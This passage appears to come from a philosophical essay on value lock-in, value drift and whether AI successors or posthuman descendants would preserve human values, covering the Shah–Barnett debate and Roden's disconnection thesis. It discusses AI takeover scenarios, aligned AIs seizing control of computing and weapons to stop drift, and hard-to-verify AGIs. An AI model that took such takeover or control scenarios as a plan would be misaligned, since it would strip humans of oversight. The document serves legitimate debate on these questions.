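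Rulers would also face fewer shocks once people had discovered nearly everything, because new inventions have often upset old orders. Rulers might still be free to change their values but never choose to. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers any event that could easily have gone differently and that predictably affects the future's value for a large part of civilisation's lifetime. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, but even a much smaller fall would mean that some of today's choices will have lasting effects.

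### Competition as an obstacle

A government can make its values permanent only if its rivals leave it free to choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over land.

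Assadi sees three ways to avoid such a future. A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that people don't want. States could agree among themselves to give up those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

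Someone who gives each escape route a 50% chance gets a minimum probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To lower the minimum to 1%, she would have to be almost 80% sure of each route, even assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

None of the three is easy to achieve. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi points out that even one that did so for a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. Hanson suspects that a government with no competitors would also slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems do.

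MacAskill thinks two countries could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them if each could verify what the machines would do. Assadi gives a reason to doubt that they could verify this. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for checking nuclear weapons during disarmament and tried to hide a flaw in it that expert readers would miss. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If future AGIs resemble today's systems, inspectors will find their weights much harder to read than an ordinary program.

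A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for trust. Foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them, and the distance between stars might similarly protect future civilisations. MacAskill notes that whoever first settled a star system might hold it indefinitely. But distance protects a people only from outsiders. The islanders' values could still change from one generation to the next, so settlers, including the patient ones in Shulman's space race, would also need a way to store their values.

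In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) leaves open whether competition or a unified government will decide the future. He adds that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering.

### Would aligned AIs secure their successors?

Barnett has raised a related problem for people who hope to save human values by aligning AI. Even if developers give good values to the first AIs that are smarter than humans, he sees no reason to assume that every later generation of AIs would keep those values.

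A critic compared this argument to telling a ten-year-old in the path of a car that her life is not at stake, because she will be a different person in twenty years anyway. Barnett replied that a better comparison would be a ninety-year-old woman, who will probably die of something else within a few years. His comparison works only if extreme drift is about as certain as death, which is disputed.

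Another critic answered that the first aligned AIs could protect the values they were given. They would control most of the computing power and weapons, so they could intervene if people or new machines drifted too far. There could be one such AI or twenty, as long as they all had the same aim. Barnett replied that variation and selection cause drift in almost any environment unless some strong force prevents it. The critic was proposing the AIs as that force, so the two disagreed mainly about whether the AIs could keep preventing drift.

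The critic's answer depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its customers ask will help them build a successor with different values if they ask for one. To protect human values, it would have to aim to pass them on to later AIs. Twenty AIs, each serving a different company, might also compete, which would recreate Assadi's problem. Barnett himself warned that a permanent global regime strict enough to stop drift might be worse than the drift.

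### How much the starting point matters

If both kinds of successor can stop their values from drifting, the gap between their starting points still matters in the long run. In the earlier example, human descendants began one step from us and AI successors began ten steps away. With drift of one step a century, that difference was almost irrelevant after ten thousand years. But if both lineages fixed their values after the first century, human descendants would stay two steps from us and AI successors eleven, for ever.

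If nobody can stop drift, the gap between posthuman descendants and AI successors may shrink. Both might drift until they had values we would consider worthless, or competition might push both towards whatever values helped them win. Hanson's comparison would then be right about the distant future, even if AI successors had started with values much further from ours.

Nobody knows which of these will happen, but the starting point can matter a great deal even if drift will probably continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future with fixed values is worth 60 under human descendants and 10 under AI successors, and that continued drift leads to a future worth 5 in either case. If drift has a 20% chance of stopping, the expected values are:

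human descendants: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 16

AI successors: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

The whole difference of 10 comes from the possibility that drift stops. So someone who ignores the starting point because they expect values to drift anyway needs to be nearly certain that they will.

AI successors might also find it easier than humans to make their values permanent, whether or not those values were good. AIs could copy themselves from the beginning, while humans would first need either uploading or an AGI they could trust. But AIs that wanted more capable successors would have the same trouble as human developers in giving them the right goals.

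Humans' starting values also differ greatly. MacAskill expects people who seize absolute power to have worse values than average, because they are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. They could also avoid hearing any argument against their views, so the values one of them fixed could be worse than a kind AI's.

MacAskill also argues that if people think nobody can predict which civilisations will turn out better in the long run, they can't object to an AI takeover on the basis of its long-run effects. The AIs would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. If people do expect that civilisation to be worse, they accept that an event this century could permanently change how good the future is. They then have reason to ask which humans will hold power, as well as whether humans will.

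### What stopping drift would cost

A civilisation that stopped all change in its values would also stop improving morally. If the Greeks of Aristotle's time had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might have lasted for ever.

MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may depend on the same process. If parents or governments could choose the values of every new person or AI, they might end that progress without a dictator or surveillance, because everyone would sincerely approve of the values they were given. People could also lock in their own values. A believer might edit his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, and his neighbours might feel pressure to prove their loyalty by doing the same.

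A civilisation could partly avoid this drawback by preserving a process of reflection instead of a fixed list of values. Its constitution might protect open debate, forbid parents from designing children who cannot disagree with them, and allow changes that well-informed people still approved of after long discussion. The AGI would enforce these rules without deciding which values people should reach.

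Such rules would be difficult to write, because overly strict ones would make the founders' prejudices permanent and overly loose ones would let values drift again through amendments. MacAskill also warns that a minimal set of norms, accepted by the whole world, could lead step by step to much tighter control. A world government strong enough to protect debate from outside competition might itself weaken debate. Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, observes that people under a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare it with, and that its leaders could stay in power by avoiding all change.

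Starting values still matter in a civilisation that preserves reflection, because reflection has to begin from something people or AIs already care about. AI successors could protect debate just as carefully as human descendants. But if they began by wanting only paperclips, their debates might never move beyond what counts as a paperclip, even over a million years.

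## Difference in degree or in kind

If reflection can work only on values that someone already holds, it matters a great deal who does the reflecting. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made this point to Matthew Barnett in April 2024, in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Barnett had argued that AIs that do not share human preferences might serve total utilitarianism about as well as humans would. Total utilitarians want the future to contain as much welfare as possible, whoever enjoys it. Shah found the idea "pretty wild", because we know that some humans are total utilitarians but not what unaligned AIs would value.

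### A million possible value systems

To explain himself, Shah imagined a million value systems that someone could build from humanity's general moral concepts, including his own. Humans hold a random sample of them, and his figures imply a sample of 1,000. The sample includes Shah's values because he is human, so an AI that gave every human value system equal weight would give his a weight of 1/1,000.

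An unaligned AI also holds a random sample, but it may not include Shah's values. If the AI holds S systems, the chance that his is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is:

(S ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ S) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000

The size of the AI's sample makes no difference. The aligned AI is a thousand times better by Shah's standard, and a utilitarian could make the same calculation for utilitarianism.

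All million systems in the model use human moral concepts, as Barnett expects of AIs pretrained on human writing. This assumption favors AI because it excludes a machine that wanted only paperclips. But the model also assumes that every system except Shah's is worthless to him, when he would probably find many nearly as good as his own. He offered it only to show why anyone with values should prefer keeping them to drawing new ones, other things being equal.

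Barnett asked whether the same reasoning applied to children. The next generation will share our general moral concepts, but we do not know what values it will hold, and it will replace everyone alive today. Shah could dismiss the worry if moral values were innate, but Barnett thought the evidence was mostly against that. History is not very reassuring either, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Barnett concluded that Shah should perhaps worry about ordinary value drift almost as much as unaligned AI.

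Shah accepted part of this. He would think it very bad if future humans saw glory only in war and had the power to impose that view on the universe. But he expected his values to correlate more closely with future humans' values than with an unaligned AI's, because he shares much more background with humans. He did not think this required innate values, since a value might help many human cultures thrive but do nothing for a culture of AIs. He also thought that people might soon set their values much more deliberately, which would reduce drift.

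### What shared background is worth after a million years

Shared background is a good reason to expect our grandchildren to resemble us. How long the resemblance lasts depends on what happens in each generation, which Shah's model leaves out. The extension below uses invented rates and is only an illustration.

Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of its values and draws the rest at random from the million. Let *w* be the starting weight of Shah's values, 1/1,000, and *b* the weight they would get in a random draw, 1/1,000,000. The second generation gives them a weight of *rw* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so their advantage over a random draw has shrunk from *w* − *b* to *r*(*w* − *b*). It shrinks by the same factor every time, and after *n* generations the weight is:

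*b* + (*w* − *b*)*r*ⁿ

If *r* is 0.999, each generation replaces only one value in a thousand. But at 25 years per generation, a million years contain 40,000 generations, and *r*ⁿ falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. By then, human descendants' expected weight is almost the same as the AI's, which stays constant because it was random from the start.

If something holds a fifth of human values in place, so that no generation resamples them, the expected weight settles near one fifth of 1/1,000, or 1/5,000.

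| Years | Weight of Shah's values among human descendants, as a multiple of the AI's | The same, if a fifth of values never change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 905 | 924 |
| 25,000 | 368 | 495 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 215 |
| 250,000 | 1.05 | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 201 |

For the first few thousand years, Shah is right whether or not anything anchors human values. Over a million years, any advantage our descendants have over AI successors depends entirely on such an anchor. Barnett and Hanson can therefore be right about the distant future even if they are wrong about the next century.

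The result without an anchor is very sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured. If each generation kept 99.99% of its values instead of 99.9%, human descendants would still give Shah's values 19 times the AI's weight after a million years. The figure of 201 is an average over two very different cases. Shah's values keep their full thousandfold advantage if the permanent fifth includes them and lose all of it otherwise. Moral universals such as returning favours are one possible anchor, but a society could keep all of them and still have no utilitarians.

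Barnett suggested that people who fear drift should try to keep the present generation alive, since its members hold its values. Shah preferred to spread his values, because many future people might agree with him more than many people do now. Keeping people alive would do little to preserve today's values if their own values changed over the centuries.

### Would AI share the anchors?

The table assumes that AI successors have no anchor. Suppose instead that an AI acquired half of the permanent human values from its training and never lost them. Its weight for Shah's values would be about 1/10,000, and the human advantage after a million years would fall from a factor of 200 to a factor of two. That would leave only a small difference in degree between the two lineages.

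An AI that starts with such values may not keep them. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the values that AI picks up in training as a seed whose survival depends on the pressures on AIs as they improve themselves. Later AIs might inherit these values from earlier models, or adopt them because they are rational, provided that their society is one where cooperation still benefits everyone. That condition is hard to meet, because humans may eventually have little to offer. A civilisation that locked in its values would not need the condition, but human descendants and AI successors could both do that.

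AI successors might also start closer to human ideals than some humans do. In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because people fall so far short of them. He notes that current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest. He is comparing AI with one person who seizes power, not with humanity as a whole. The advantage Shah describes comes from the whole sample of humans, and it would mostly disappear if a single human with other values took control.

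Barnett also objected that the model made utilitarianism look more fragile than he thought it was. He listed large changes that might leave the world just as good by an impartial standard, such as editing human genes, uploading human minds to computers, or living alongside conscious aliens who arrived through a portal. He argued that if any such change would ruin utilitarian values, we should not expect future humans to keep them either.

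Shah replied that editing and uploading seemed broadly fine to him, because he expected the resulting people's values to correlate strongly with his own. He thought utilitarian values of this broad kind were not fragile. He was more worried about the aliens than about human-level unaligned AI, because people would have less control over the aliens, but he was even more worried about unaligned AI in general, because it could become superintelligent. He added that he had barely thought about these cases. His ranking depends on expected correlation and control, and he does not treat being human as a separate criterion.

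### Feeling as the source of moral concern

A difference in kind would need something that human descendants keep and AI successors cannot have. Shah's best candidate was that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. He thought this was part of the reason some humans are utilitarians. If they were utilitarians only because the idea is simple and uses concepts that AIs also learn, AIs would be about as likely to adopt it.

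Barnett compared utilitarianism to building pyramids. He argued that humans are not very interested in pyramids, so it would not be surprising if AIs built as many as we do, or more. Shah expected AIs to build fewer, because people had particular reasons for building pyramids, perhaps that they were especially easy to build at the time, and those reasons may not apply to AIs. He thought that if all we know about a mind is that it differs from ours, we should expect it to lack many of our specific traits, including specific moral concerns.

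Barnett replied that AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain, for the reasons he had drawn from octopuses and theories of consciousness. He also expected them to have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are experiencing, because it is so useful. He granted that they might lack affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling, but he doubted that utilitarians need it. Utilitarianism seemed to him more common among autistic people, whom he described as having less affective empathy. His evidence is anecdotal, and many psychologists would dispute his description of autism. Shah's answer would hold even if the anecdote were accurate, because nearly all humans have some affective empathy, and comparing people with more and less of it tells us little about minds with none.

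Shah also gave a reason to doubt that AIs would feel pain. An animal has to act and learn with the same brain, and pain may be how it learns to avoid what has just hurt it. AI developers separate acting from learning. They run a model, score its output, and use the score to adjust its parameters. The model never receives the score as an input, so there is no obvious point at which it could experience the score as pain. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20%, which he called a made-up number. Even if it is right, the argument depends on how a mind learns, not on whether it descends from humans. An AI that had to learn from its own injuries might need pain, and posthuman descendants who learned by downloading skills might not.

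If Heylighen is right that only something with a life to maintain can feel, today's living things differ in kind from today's language models. But his view is a problem for anyone who trusts human descendants, because it may also rule out feeling in brain emulations. An emulation has no body to keep alive and depends on other people for its electricity, much as a language model does. If it could still feel because its maker had copied the machinery of feeling, the need to stay alive would matter only for how feeling began, and engineers might copy that machinery into an AI too.

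Human history shows that feeling is also not enough to produce concern for everyone's welfare. Barnett pointed out that people have many intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. For example, most would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals in them, and would not want protected land covered with data centres even if the computers contained vast numbers of happy minds. AIs might lack these intuitions. Shah replied that AIs might equally lack the intuitions that make people utilitarians, and that an AI with neither kind would not be a utilitarian. Barnett did not think the two cases were symmetrical, but put off explaining why.

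Late in the exchange, it became clear that Barnett and Shah had been imagining different kinds of AI. Barnett used "unaligned" for any AI that did not share the exact preferences of its maker or user. Employees are unaligned with their employers in this sense, yet most cooperate and share the surrounding culture. Barnett assumed that companies would keep training AIs to behave in human-compatible ways even if every alignment researcher resigned. Shah said he might well agree with Barnett about such AIs, but would describe them as a sign that alignment had gone rather well.

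Barnett and Shah were closer on the utilitarian question than their tone suggested. Barnett put the chance that alignment work makes the future worse for total utilitarians at above 30%, and perhaps above 40%. Shah also thought this was plausible, though he found the case for human control much stronger than anything Barnett had said against it. He added that he worked on alignment to promote his own values, which may not be utilitarian. By that standard his original argument still applies, because an impartial good that AIs could supply would not replace the other things he cares about.

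### Caring about the species itself

Some people would say the difference is one of kind because human descendants are human. Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism". It could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years, at the cost of billions of lives, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He rejects it because it rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable. *The standard case for delaying AI* similarly argues that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for our own species. Barnett says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he would give unaligned AIs some control of the future as readily as he would human children who did not share his exact values.

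Barnett is right that such a preference is partial, but people are often partial without being unreasonable, as parents are towards their own children. Its weakness here is that species membership would not cover every posthuman descendant. An uploaded mind does not belong to *Homo sapiens*, and people who rewrote enough of their genes might not either. Someone who wants to include them has to care about ancestry or resemblance instead, and both come in degrees.

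### Can anyone judge posthumans in advance?

Shah and Barnett both made forecasts about minds that do not exist. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) argued that nobody can yet evaluate such minds, whether they come from people or from machines.

Roden uses the term "Wide Human" for the network of people, languages, tools and institutions on which human life depends. Even a toothbrush is part of it. A being becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it, or an ancestor of it, to function and reproduce outside this network. Roden's "posthumans" therefore include AI successors as well as posthuman descendants. Current AI systems do not qualify, since people still have to build, power and maintain them.

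His definition leaves open what posthumans' minds would be like. They might think without language, or form a swarm of small machines that has experiences but no self. Such a swarm might be unable to see itself as having a life that could go well or badly, and it is hard to say whether more of its experience would make the future better. As Roden argues in *Posthuman Life*, we also cannot anticipate how posthumans would assess the world.

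He thinks this uncertainty will last until posthumans appear. Many unrelated technologies might produce them, and we can't be sure that a technology is feasible until someone has built a working version. Even then, people may be able to discover the result only by letting the process run. When George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal logic in the nineteenth century, for instance, nobody could have foreseen that programming languages would grow out of it. Roden (2011) allowed that a powerful enough simulation might predict the break, but such a simulation might also be powerful enough to cause it.

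This creates what Roden calls the "posthuman impasse". Our technology may produce posthumans, and it would be irresponsible not to assess whether that would be good, but we may be unable to. He responds that people can judge posthumans once some exist, so anyone who wants to assess them has an interest in creating them or becoming one. He considers the objection that caution should come first, and replies that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving a technology up. A milder rule would apply only when there is evidence of harm, but he argues that this evidence will not arrive until a break is already close.

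If Roden is right, Hanson cannot know that human descendants will be as alien as AI successors, and Yudkowsky cannot know that nearly all AI successors will create nothing of value. But we may still have reason to prefer one unknown future to another, just as someone choosing between two sealed boxes may prefer the one a friend packed. Shah's claim that different minds will tend to lack our traits is a starting estimate that could support such a preference without a detailed picture of the future. We can also judge futures that we cannot predict. We do not know whether our successors will be conscious, but most of us can already say that a universe without any conscious beings would be a terrible loss.

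Roden's proposed solution is less convincing than his diagnosis. An interest in finding something out rarely justifies every way of finding out. Doctors test a drug's safety on a few volunteers, not on the whole population. Something similar may be possible here, because Roden thinks the break could come gradually, and that some beings might be able to think in both the old and new ways and interpret for each side. He denies that posthumans would be in principle impossible to understand. But people who became posthuman to find out what it was like would judge it with posthuman preferences, which is the difficulty Paul raised about vampires.

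In his later book, *Posthuman Life*, Roden suggests that posthumans might reflect and deliberate better than we do, and so be more moral. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this leaves out moral motivation and emotion, a criticism that bears on Shah's argument. A being could reason perfectly about suffering without wanting to prevent it.

Roden's definition also lets us predict that successors who behaved well only because they needed people would lose that reason as soon as they became posthuman in his sense. Compassion that they felt for its own sake could survive the change, whether they inherited it from human parents or acquired it in training.
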